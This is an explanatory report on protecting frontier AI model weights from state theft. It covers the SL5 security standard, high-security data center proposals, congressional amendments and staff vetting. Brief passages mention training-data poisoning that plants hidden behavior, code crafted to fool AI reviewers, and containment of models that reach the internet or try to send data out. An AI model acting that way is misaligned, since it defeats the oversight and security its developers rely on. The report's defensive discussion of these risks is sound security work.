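The last column shows a problem for a lab that has automated its research. Such a lab may want thousands of agents at work, but at 100 kilobits a second only about 60 could send out everything they write. The task force suggests several ways to reduce traffic over the link. The lab can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. It can strip out the model's reasoning and send only the answer, which would let ten times as many agents share the link if reasoning made up nine-tenths of their output. Or the covered model can send a short plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. All of this assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs, and the task force accepts that a lab would need other controls if they weren't.

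A cap does little to protect the outputs themselves, which are also worth stealing because a rival can train its own model on them. The task force counts outputs among the assets to protect, but they have to leave the enclave to be useful.

### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the capped link must be moved on encrypted drives. This would be a serious problem for a company that wants to train one model across several data centers.

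When sites train a model together, each computes adjustments to the weights, called gradients, and the sites combine them. In ordinary training, a full set of gradients has one number for each weight, so it can be about as large as the model. Exchanging a terabyte of gradients once at 1 megabit per second would take about three months, and a conventional training run may need many thousands of exchanges.

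A courier who delivers one terabyte a day on drives moves data at an average of about 93 megabits a second, though each delivery takes hours to arrive. The task force's one example, which it labels speculative, is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of gradients by courier. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting a task many times and receiving scores, and each site can generate attempts for a long time without data from the others. Whether a frontier model would train well this way is unknown, and the draft acknowledges that training across sites may prove infeasible. The drives also carry far more data out of the enclave than the cap allows, so the security of the weights depends on the encryption keys and the people who handle the drives.

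Ordinary traffic between sites on the SL5 network can still use long-distance lines. On each line, the company must encrypt all traffic with at least two devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that if one has a flaw or a back door, the other still protects the traffic. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". Each device must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic equipment. Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area must also run through physically protected cabling, even when it is encrypted. SCIF rules require such cabling only for unencrypted traffic.

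The task force isn't sure this is enough. The NSA certifies stricter encryptors, called Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get them. It is also unclear whether any number of encryptors can secure a long line against a state. If they can, there would be a case for connecting enclaves by network instead of using couriers. Otherwise, a lab that wanted SL5 protection might have to fit each training run into one very large site. Reliability is a smaller question. A secure encryptor blocks all traffic when it fails, and the task force hasn't worked out what backup arrangement would keep the network running.

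### Chips that shut out their host

AI models run on accelerators, specialized chips such as Nvidia's. Each group of accelerators sits in a server whose ordinary processor, the host, loads the data and controls the accelerators. If the host can read an accelerator's memory, an attacker who takes over the host can read the weights.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats the accelerator's host as potentially hostile. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them only after cutting off the host's access to the relevant memory. When the computation is done, the accelerator encrypts any data that has to leave and restores the host's access. The encryption keys stay in a part of the accelerator that the host can't read. Accelerators also encrypt the data they send to one another, so an attacker who taps the cables between them can't read it.

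Before anyone sends weights to an accelerator, the accelerator must prove that it is genuine and running approved firmware, using a key that the manufacturer embeds in the chip. This procedure is called remote attestation. The accelerator also rejects any firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an attacker has full control of the host. This makes the manufacturer's signing key a very attractive target. The task force also wants protection against tampering from the design stage onward, because someone who alters a chip during production can install a back door that bypasses all the other protections.

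The weights must be unencrypted somewhere inside the chip during a computation. An attacker with physical access could try to read them there, so the chip has to detect tampering and perhaps erase its contents.

Commercial chips don't do all this yet. The task force reported in March that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators relied on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial security claims excluded physical attacks. Chip makers have to add the missing features before they send a design to the factory, so labs need to ask for them years in advance and write them into purchase contracts. When the chips arrive, the lab must test a sample by trying to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware.

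However diligent a lab is, it can't use suitable accelerators until someone sells them, and the task force doesn't know whether that will happen in time. If it doesn't, an accreditation scheme could refuse every lab, or an authorizing official could accept the weakness and rely more heavily on the isolated network and the bandwidth cap. A pass-or-fail scheme like CMMC would have trouble allowing the second option.

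### Screening what comes in

A network without outside connections still needs a steady supply of outside data, and some of it may be malicious. An attacker can plant text on the web that gives a model hidden behavior if the lab trains on it, or write code meant to fool an AI system that reviews code. The overlay extends the catalog's existing rules on malicious software to such data.

All external data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors scan it, whether it is text, code, images, audio or video, and the lab quarantines anything they flag. Human reviewers then check all the quarantined data, or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work. The lab also records which detector version scanned which data, so it can rescan old data when the detectors improve.

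Detectors are the weak point. The task force admits that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It requires labs to invest in better ones but isn't certain that the necessary breakthroughs will come, and it doesn't know how anyone would test or certify a detector. Certification could show that a lab isolates and screens its data, which is useful, but it couldn't guarantee that the data is clean.

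For hardware, the task force mostly points to NIST's existing supply chain guidance, SP 800-161. A lab keeps an inventory of its suppliers, assesses them continuously and makes them pass its security requirements on to their subcontractors. It inspects critical components before use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Where no supplier is trustworthy enough, the lab develops the component itself. The guidance also favors buying from several suppliers, which is difficult because so few companies make advanced AI chips. The task force allows other precautions where there is no choice of supplier.

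### OpenAI takes models in training off the internet

At least one developer has adopted something resembling part of this design. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, after a series of incidents (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave more detail on November 18, including a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

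The stored copy of the web partly resembles the SL5 staging area, since a company can examine stored pages before a model sees them. But OpenAI's measure is meant to contain models, whereas the SL5 network is mainly meant to keep out spies. Blocking a model's access to the web doesn't by itself stop an engineer with remote access, or an intruder using the engineer's password, from copying the weights. An alarm for models that reach the internet also suggests that some route to it may remain, and the SL5 network shouldn't have one. The task force has put off measures aimed specifically at misaligned models until a later revision, though it expects many of the defenses against states to work against misaligned models too.

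OpenAI, one of the leading developers, now trains its models without the live internet. This weakens one practical objection to the SL5 network, that frontier models need the live internet to learn how to use it.

### NIST's own overlays

NIST has a separate project to adapt its catalog to AI, originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because a September executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned use cases. Four are for organizations that use generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents or groups of agents, and the fifth is for AI developers.

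The developer overlay is the most relevant to model weights. As outlined in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would link the catalog to SP 800-218A, which covers secure software development for generative AI and identifies a model's security-critical parts, and to a NIST draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST describes this work as "resources pending".

Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the first two volumes as public drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish all five in 2027, if resources allowed. The developer volume is fourth in the planned order. In late October 2026, the project page still listed nothing newer than the outline.

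The outline assumes that an AI system is moderate-impact and already implements the catalog's moderate baseline. That suits its two examples, software that predicts when machinery will need repair and software that screens job applicants, but not a frontier model, whose theft could do severe harm. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

Both projects use SC-7(10), which requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration (unauthorized removal) of information and to test whether it can. The SL5 Task Force uses this control to impose the bandwidth cap. NIST applies it once the model is in use, to stop people from extracting information about the model or its training data through the application itself. In its outline, NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. That is reasonable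 for a résumé screener, but a frontier lab's training cluster may hold the company's most valuable model months before any customer sees it.

NIST's overlay project does little about theft by states so far, although the underlying catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), lists foreign intelligence entities among the threats it addresses. NIST has proposed adding some controls to the predictive AI overlay that would help against spies, including penetration testing and dividing a system into separate parts, but the outline has no text for them yet. The overlays will also be optional, and NIST presents them as a starting point from which organizations can borrow as much or as little as they like.

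An agency writing a contract would probably find a NIST overlay easier to cite than a nonprofit's draft. But if the developer volume also starts from the moderate baseline, an agency worried about foreign spies will have to add stricter controls. It could take them from the SL5 draft without much rewriting, since both overlays use the same catalog and numbering.

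## What is a high-security AI data center, and who has proposed building one?

The term "high-security AI data center" has no official definition, but people who propose building one usually mean a data center where even a well-funded foreign intelligence service would struggle to steal an AI model or tamper with it. Commercial data centers already have fences, guards and locked cages, but their designers worried mostly about burglary and power cuts, and much less about spies recording the servers' radio emissions from a nearby vehicle.

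The most detailed public design is in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which takes its building rules from ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' directive on SCIFs. The standard keeps most of the directive's terms but changes a few. "SL5-protected information", meaning covered models and secrets, replaces classified information. The company's own vetting grade replaces a government clearance, and the company's chief security officer or site security manager acts as the accrediting official.

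### Red Zones and Black Zones

The draft divides a site into zones according to what its computers can reach. Any machine with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone, a physically hardened area. A Black Zone has no such path. An office can therefore be a Red Zone even if it stores no weights. For example, if a researcher can query a covered model from a desk, the room needs hardened walls. Payroll computers in the same building can be in a Black Zone if no network connects the two areas.

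The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they can't open and must block radio waves and light. Ducts, pipes and cables must not weaken the barrier where they pass through it. Staff enter and leave through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. The vestibule requires more than one proof of identity and has sensors to detect anyone who slips in behind a colleague. Alarm sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside.

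Further layers, such as a perimeter fence and controlled areas within the building, surround the Red Zone and give guards a chance to notice an intruder early. The task force suggests considering these layers when choosing a site. Hardened conduit or alarmed casings protect the cabling that carries a weight enclave's traffic out of the Red Zone, even between two buildings on the same campus.

### Rules for rooms where people talk

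The SCIF rules suit places where officials read and discuss secret documents. Some of the rules fit a hall of AI chips badly, because it has a few technicians, a lot of noise and almost no conversation. The assessments in this table are judgments, since the task force hasn't sorted the rules this way.

| Rule | Researchers' office | Hall of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed walls, floor and ceiling | Fits | Fits, but cooling and power need large openings |
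| No windows | Fits, though staff may dislike it | Fits easily |
| Soundproofing | Fits | Mostly unnecessary |
| No wireless devices | Fits, at some inconvenience | Fits |
| Secrets locked away when nobody is there | Fits papers and drives | Doesn't fit running machines |
| Shielding against stray signals | Fits | Fits, but nobody has settled how much |

The draft requires soundproofing to Sound Group 3 or 4. Under the government's SCIF specifications, someone outside a Group 3 room might faintly hear loud speech but couldn't understand it, and outside a Group 4 room even very loud sounds are faint or inaudible. This is useful in offices, because research ideas leak easily through conversation, but much less useful in the data hall. In 2013, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer showed that sound can leak a computer's secrets by recovering an encryption key from the faint noise of a laptop's electronics,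 but they were listening to one computer, while the hall contains thousands with their fans running.

ICD 705 also requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is stored in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. Running servers can't be locked away in such containers, so a hall of chips seems to count as open storage and should fall under the 5-minute rule. Many large data centers are in rural areas with cheap land and power, where the police may be half an hour away. Such a site would need its own armed guards around the clock.

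A thief can also steal a lot of data in five minutes. Links between AI servers commonly run at 400 gigabits a second, which moves a terabyte in 20 seconds. Pulling a drive out of a server takes about as long. A fast alarm response is more useful against slower physical attacks, such as opening a chip to read its memory or hiding a listening device in a rack. The site has to rely on encryption and on keeping intruders out to protect against quick theft.

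### Stray signals

An eavesdropper can sometimes work out what electronic equipment is processing from the weak radio waves it gives off and the small disturbances it causes in its power supply. TEMPEST is the government's traditional name for its standards against this kind of spying. The draft requires radio shielding around each Red Zone and dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply. Weight enclaves also need shielded racks that meet a National Security Agency specification, NSA 94-106.

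Shielding against such faint signals mainly protects keys, passwords and short pieces of text, such as a researcher's question and the model's answer, rather than the weights themselves, which take up terabytes. If an eavesdropper in the van extracted one correct bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes. A spy service that already had an encrypted copy of the weights could use the stolen key to decrypt it.

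How much shielding the racks need is an open question. Every 10 decibels of shielding cuts the escaping power to a tenth. The NSA specification calls for about 100 decibels over much of its frequency range, which lets through one ten-billionth of the power. The task force is considering a reduced version of the specification. It also hasn't decided how to classify Red Zones under the TEMPEST rules.

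Distance could justify some reduction in shielding. A radio signal weakens by about 20 decibels when the receiver is moved ten times farther away, so a hall 300 meters from its fence has an advantage over an office 30 meters from the street. Distance doesn't protect against a receiver smuggled into the hall, but shielded racks do, so there is a case for them even on a remote site.

### Getting the heat out

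A data hall probably differs most from a SCIF in its cooling. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as dozens of homes, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Everything that carries the heat away has to cross the sealed barrier.

The coolant flow a rack needs equals its power divided by the heat each unit of coolant absorbs. If air warms by 15°C as it passes through, each rack needs about 6.6 cubic meters of air per second. At 5 meters per second, that requires an opening of 1.3 square meters per rack. The government's SCIF specifications call for bars, grilles or similar protection on openings larger than 96 square inches (0.06 square meters), because a person might crawl through. A 100-megawatt hall has room for about 800 of these racks, so cooling it with outside air would require more than 1,000 square meters of openings.

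Water makes this much easier. If it warms by 10°C, the same rack needs only 2.9 liters a second, which fits through a pipe a little over 4 centimeters wide. The densest AI racks already use liquid cooling, so the industry has been moving toward designs that suit a sealed room, though not for security reasons. Metal pipes can conduct stray signals out of the room, but builders can secure a few pipes more easily than a wall full of vents.

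A 100-megawatt hall needs about 2,400 liters of water a second to carry away its heat. The chillers or cooling towers that cool this water must be in contact with the outside air, and the transformers that supply the hall's electricity also stand outdoors. An attacker could reach this equipment without entering the Red Zone.

Red Zones are harder to isolate from one another when they share power, cooling or fire suppression. Someone with access to one zone might learn something about another from a shared power line, and one damaged pump could stop both. The task force lists this among its open questions. It matters most for a company that wants to convert part of an existing data center, because the secure hall would probably share these services with the rest of the building.

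### Theft or sabotage?

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adopts only "an applicable subset" of the ICD 705 rules, and the subset depends on which threats a company wants to guard against. A company might be concerned only about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or it might also want protection against sabotage, the theft of research methods, and AI systems that act on their own. The draft doesn't list which rules apply to which threats.

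If theft of the weights is the only concern, an ordinary fence is enough for the cooling plant, because the weights aren't stored there. If sabotage is also a concern, the plant is an obvious target. A dense rack must shut down within minutes without cooling, so an attacker who disabled the pumps could halt a training run without going near the chips. The company would need to guard the pumps, the transformers and perhaps the water supply, and install spares. The soundproofed offices become relevant if the company also wants to protect its methods from theft. The ban on wireless devices helps in every case, including that of a misaligned model trying to send data out.

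Any certificate would have to name the subset of ICD 705 requirements it covers. Otherwise, two companies could both advertise a building that follows ICD 705 when only one had protected its power supply. The task force thinks SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, with separate overlays for AI data centers and for SCIFs where staff work with AI. Separate rules seem sensible, since most of the mismatches come from applying one set to both data halls and offices.

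### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration called for high-security data centers in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan predicts that agencies will use AI models with some of the government's most sensitive data, and concludes that the data centers running these models must withstand the most capable state attackers. This requirement is close to RAND's description of SL5, though the plan doesn't use the term.

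The plan recommends writing new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council, and NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead the work and consult industry. The plan also recommends getting more agencies to use classified computing environments that can handle AI at scale.

Both recommendations concern buildings where the government uses AI. A different part of the plan covers companies' own training clusters. It tells agencies to work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders, but it sets no building standard for those clusters.

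The government has made more visible progress on using AI than on writing standards. The Defense Department's May 2026 agreements put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, the kind of adoption the plan was meant to encourage. But no standard for high-security AI data centers appears to be public as of early December 2026. NIST's control overlays cover software and data, not buildings. The agencies may have written a classified standard, which a cleared contractor could use but most AI companies couldn't.

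### Nevo's three stages

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposed a way to get a high-security AI data center built in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress. Nevo argues that no existing site can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and doubts that anyone will build one that can without government support.

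The plan starts with a feasibility study by CAISI, the Defense Department and the Department of Energy. They would check whether any existing government or commercial site is suitable for conversion, and work out the construction requirements, the legal authority and a way to run the facility.

Next, one of the two departments would pay for small pilot sites that run finished models but can't do pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Pretraining a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, but a pilot could fit in one room because a single Blackwell rack has over 13 terabytes of fast memory, more than enough for a one-terabyte model. Engineers would use the pilot to test the parts of an SL5 design and train staff, and government clients could run sensitive work there.

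The government would only then build full-scale SL5 facilities, which Nevo estimates would cost tens of billions of dollars. The Defense Department or the Department of Energy would lead, with help from Homeland Security, Commerce, the intelligence agencies, AI labs, chip makers and cloud companies. The government would own the buildings, and partnerships with private organizations would run them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Only vetted people needed to operate the site could enter.

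Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't do this by themselves. First, they bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. If a foreign state plants a back door to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in the meantime. Second, companies compete fiercely, so one that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't. The first reason applies more to sabotage than to theft. A company whose best model is stolen may face a new competitor within weeks, so it has a strong commercial motive to guard the weights, though perhaps not strong enough to justify paying for defenses against a state.

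One objection is that the government might spend tens of billions of dollars on a building that it turns out not to need, or that is out of date when it opens. AI hardware changes quickly, and a hall designed for 120-kilowatt racks may not suit later equipment. Nevo answers that the program would keep options open. The tools would be ready if AI became important enough to need them, and developing them wouldn't slow anyone down. That is a good argument for the study and the pilots, which are cheap by comparison. It is weaker for the full-scale sites, where most of the money is spent before anyone knows whether the sites are needed.

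Nevo also suggests using the pilots as emergency shelters for a model that turns out, after training, to be critical to protect. By then the weights have been on the company's own cluster for weeks or months, and staff may have made several copies. Moving the model to a pilot site would help only if the company deleted every other copy and no one had already taken one. The company would also lose most of its customers for that model, since a pilot couldn't serve millions of people. A company seems unlikely to agree to this without a legal order or compensation.

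The buildings would also need better hardware. Nevo points out that the government has been reluctant to share its anti-tamper technology, and proposes licensing or releasing some of it to chip designers. CAISI or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would maintain test sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware, including by reading its stray signals. This might improve the weak physical protection of commercial accelerators.

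### Houchin's demonstration program

Representative Houchin (2026), an Indiana Republican, proposed a program much like Nevo's early stages in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Houchin submitted the text in June for the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. The amendment would require the secretary of defense to "construct, prototype, and perform testing" on highly secure data centers, in consultation with the director of the NSA and the head of CAISI.

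The program would look for ways to protect model weights from theft, sabotage and unauthorized access by states. It would cover physical security, cybersecurity, supply chains, insiders and incident response. One task is to prototype inference-only clusters, which run models but don't train them. These clusters should prevent anyone from extracting or changing the weights, and should be able to prove, cryptographically if necessary, that they run only approved workloads. The SL5 draft has a similar requirement for the chips in its enclaves, and the task force doubted that current hardware could fully meet it.

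The department would also assess whether existing federal security frameworks are good enough for AI that supports classified work. If its engineers built a cluster to IL6 and ICD 705 and a skilled test team still got the weights out, that would be strong evidence for new rules. If the team failed, the Pentagon could decide not to write them. Most of the debate on this question has so far relied on expert opinion, so even a small test would add a lot.

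The secretary would have to brief Congress within 180 days of the law's enactment and report the results within a year. A new data center usually takes longer than that to build, especially one with shielded walls, so the department would probably convert a room or a small existing site. The amendment calls for the department to produce budgets and cost estimates for building or converting facilities, but it names no sum of money.

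### Harrigan's centralized project

Representative Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, raises a much larger idea in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment is mainly about preparing the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. Among many other duties, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would assess the value of a centralized, highly secure, Pentagon-led project to develop AGI.

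The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff and resources, its physical and digital security, its defenses against Chinese espionage, emergency plans, and geopolitics. The project invites comparison with the Manhattan Project, but the amendment would only require an official to study whether it is worth having.

Under the Harrigan text, the officer would also prepare strategies to protect model weights and core research insights from nation-states, and define which AI systems would gravely threaten national security if an adversary stole them. That definition could draw on how the Department of Energy handles Restricted Data, nuclear information that is "born secret", or classified from the moment it is created. A study can't extend that legal treatment to AI, but it might provide the first draft of a bill that would.

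Harrigan's amendment would rewrite a section of the fiscal 2019 defense law that covers the Pentagon's AI work. According to the research institute LawAI, the fiscal 2026 law separately requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including AGI. The amendment would give a named official a much longer list of tasks, with a first report due in 180 days.

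### What became of the amendments

The House adopted versions of both amendments, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor action on the bill. Each was part of a large package that members approved by voice vote, so there is no record of who supported it. Harrigan's package also dealt with ship lighting and dietary supplements. The votes show that neither idea met serious resistance, but they don't show that most members had thought about either one.

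The adopted versions may be narrower than the ones from June. The House Republican Cloakroom describes Houchin's as directing the department to assess existing AI data center security frameworks and tools for the risk of state espionage, and doesn't mention building or prototyping anything. For Harrigan's, it mentions tracking China's AI capabilities and preparing to counter hostile AI, but not AGI or a centralized project. These one-sentence summaries may leave things out. But if Houchin's lost its prototypes, only a review of paperwork remains, which would be much less useful than a test on real machines.

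The full House later passed the bill. According to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version, S. 4784, failed 50 to 46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes it needed, and a senator moved to take up the bill again on July 27. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate hadn't passed one.

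The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed only House documents in December 2026, with no compromise text, so each amendment seems to have passed only one chamber. Negotiators can keep, rewrite or drop them, and if Congress doesn't finish the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

### Whose models would be inside?

These proposals use similar terms for buildings with different purposes. Some are for running AI on the government's secrets, and others are for training a company's next model.

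| Proposal | What would run there | Could a company train its own frontier model there? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | AI for military and intelligence work | Not the purpose |
| Nevo's pilot sites | Government work, and company models in an emergency | No, the sites couldn't do pretraining |
| Nevo's full-scale sites | Strategically important AI | Apparently, though the government would own the site |
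| Houchin's program, as submitted | Test systems, with a focus on classified work | Unclear |
| Harrigan's project, if it went ahead | AI that the Pentagon develops | No, the Pentagon would lead the project |
| SL5 draft | The company's most capable models | Yes |

Only the SL5 draft focuses on the place where a frontier model is kept for its first months. The sites in the AI Action Plan would not make a developer's training cluster harder to steal from, but they would still be useful. A stolen log of intelligence analysts' questions could do great damage even if the model were public, and a secure building would prevent that theft.

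Government sites could also help private ones indirectly. The first secure AI hall will be the hardest to build, because nobody knows yet how much shielding it needs or how to isolate its cooling. If a federal program worked this out and published the results, a company could copy the design for its own cluster. But if the agencies classified the design so that only cleared contractors could read it, it would do little for a developer's ordinary training site.

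The most direct solution would be for companies to train their models in a government-owned building, but this would also be the most awkward. Officials would have to decide which company got the space. Competing labs might have to share a site and worry about each other's engineers. A company that fell out with the government could lose access to its main computers, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that this is a realistic worry. Many developers would probably rather build their own facility to a federal standard.

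### Is anyone building one?

The SL5 draft is a plan for data centers that don't exist yet. There is no public sign that anyone has started to build one, or even a pilot of the kind Nevo describes.

More conventional classified facilities are growing. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for federal agencies, including its cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret work, and to break ground in 2026. These sites extend an existing classified cloud, so they will presumably follow the current rules for classified systems. The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, a government site, already runs a commercial model without training it. The site might be a cheap place to begin the kind of test Houchin proposed, since it already has guards, walls and a classified network.

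## Who would vet the staff and inspect the site?

Securing a building does little to stop an engineer who already works inside it. In December 2026 the NSA warned that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' models, research and people, as Lotz reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026). Accreditation for model weights would therefore have to cover the people who can access them, and someone would have to vet those people and inspect the site.

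The labs have begun vetting staff themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own employees. Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. Former intelligence officers know what to look for in an applicant, but they no longer have access to the government's files.

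### Five sensitivity levels

Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the access the job gives to covered models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for jobs with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. The company reviews these levels every year and whenever a job changes. It also assigns levels to outside developers who work on its systems.

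| Level | Background check | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | More than at SenL-2 | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and references | More than at SenL-3 | Give notice of travel; accept two-person authorization |
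| SenL-5 | Form and interviews, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The task force calls the form a "Private SF-86", after the questionnaire applicants fill in for a federal security clearance. A separate framework document sets out the detailed criteria for each level.

Physical access depends on the same scale. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and the company logs what they do. Two authorized people must also be present at all times, so nobody is alone with the equipment. Keeping two people in a data hall around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or nine full-time custodians, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

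These rules suit a data hall better than an office. Research offices can be Red Zones too, and every researcher in one would need either SenL-5 status or a constant escort. Escorting hundreds of researchers isn't practical, but giving them all SenL-5 status would extend a level meant for a few custodians to much of the research staff.

The two-person rule is much more effective when that group is small. Suppose each person at SenL-5 has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign service, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them do is about 0.4% in a group of 10, 6% in a group of 40 and 80% in a group of 300. To collude, the two would still have to share a handler or find each other, and then get onto the same shift. A later revision of the standard could keep the group small by separating permission to sit in a secure office from permission to handle the weights.

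### What a private employer can't find out

The private form can ask much the same questions as the real one, but a company has far fewer ways to check the answers. A federal investigator can search the files of the FBI and the intelligence agencies, which might show that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign government. A company can look only at court records, credit reports and whatever else it may lawfully obtain. Lying on the federal form is a crime, while lying to an employer usually costs only the job. Some agencies also use polygraph tests, which federal law bars most private employers from requiring. (Many scientists doubt that polygraphs work anyway.)

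A company can at least check its custodians often. Its 13-month cycle is shorter than the traditional five years between investigations of Top Secret clearance holders, though agencies have been replacing those periodic investigations with continuous automated checks.

The task force describes its scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, and doubts that this is enough for SL5. That doubt seems right, because a state willing to spend years on an operation could easily build a clean history for one applicant, or recruit someone years after they passed their first check.

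### State law and foreign staff

State law makes some of the checks even harder. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports by outside firms. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. These rules are a sensible protection against mistakes for most jobs, but in a counterintelligence check they could tip off a spy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent checks for foreign influence, because such an assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

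Monitoring raises similar questions. California gives employees rights over the personal data their employer collects, and Illinois lets people sue a company that takes fingerprints or face scans without written consent. The task force lists monitoring in both states among its open questions. The Illinois law looks manageable, since a company can ask for consent before it installs a fingerprint reader at the door. Showing candidates a counterintelligence report looks harder, since doing so would probably defeat the report's purpose.

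As Just Security suggests, the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the findings and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs. Innocent applicants couldn't correct errors behind a secret recommendation. People refused a federal clearance can usually appeal, and a scheme for labs would need a similar process.

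Citizenship is a bigger difficulty because only US citizens can normally hold a federal clearance. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so requiring a clearance for all work on frontier models would exclude a large part of the field.

Something close to this happened briefly in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

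Companies that handle export-controlled technology use a less drastic method, the technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and under which conditions. US rules on military technology already allow some transfers to foreign employees after the employer screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. Just Security proposes a graded version for AI labs. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would face a closer review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face the most rigorous review. The lab would also log the inputs and outputs of its internal models, since a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any stored file.

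Screening suits an AI lab better than a citizenship rule, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit Americans too. But the policy under military export rules is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so a lab might still have to keep Chinese researchers out of some weapons-related tests even if they passed screening.

Staff in offices abroad would be harder to vet. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other US labs have European offices. European data protection law restricts how private employers may use criminal records, and US investigators can't freely conduct interviews in another country. The task force hasn't settled how to judge whether foreign screening is equivalent. Allied governments vet their own officials, so agreeing to accept one another's results would probably work better than copying the American process everywhere.

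### Nuclear plants and defense contractors

The government already helps some private employers vet their staff. In a plan for secure data centers, Nevo proposes that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a precedent but acknowledges that the screening may require changes to employment law.

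Under NRC rules, anyone who wants unescorted access to a nuclear power plant must give fingerprints, which the NRC passes to the FBI for a criminal history check. The plant's operator confirms the person's identity and employment history, checks their credit record and asks others about their character. The person also takes a psychological assessment and drug and alcohol tests. The operator decides whether to grant access, and anyone it refuses can ask for a review. Supervisors watch people who have access for changes in behavior.

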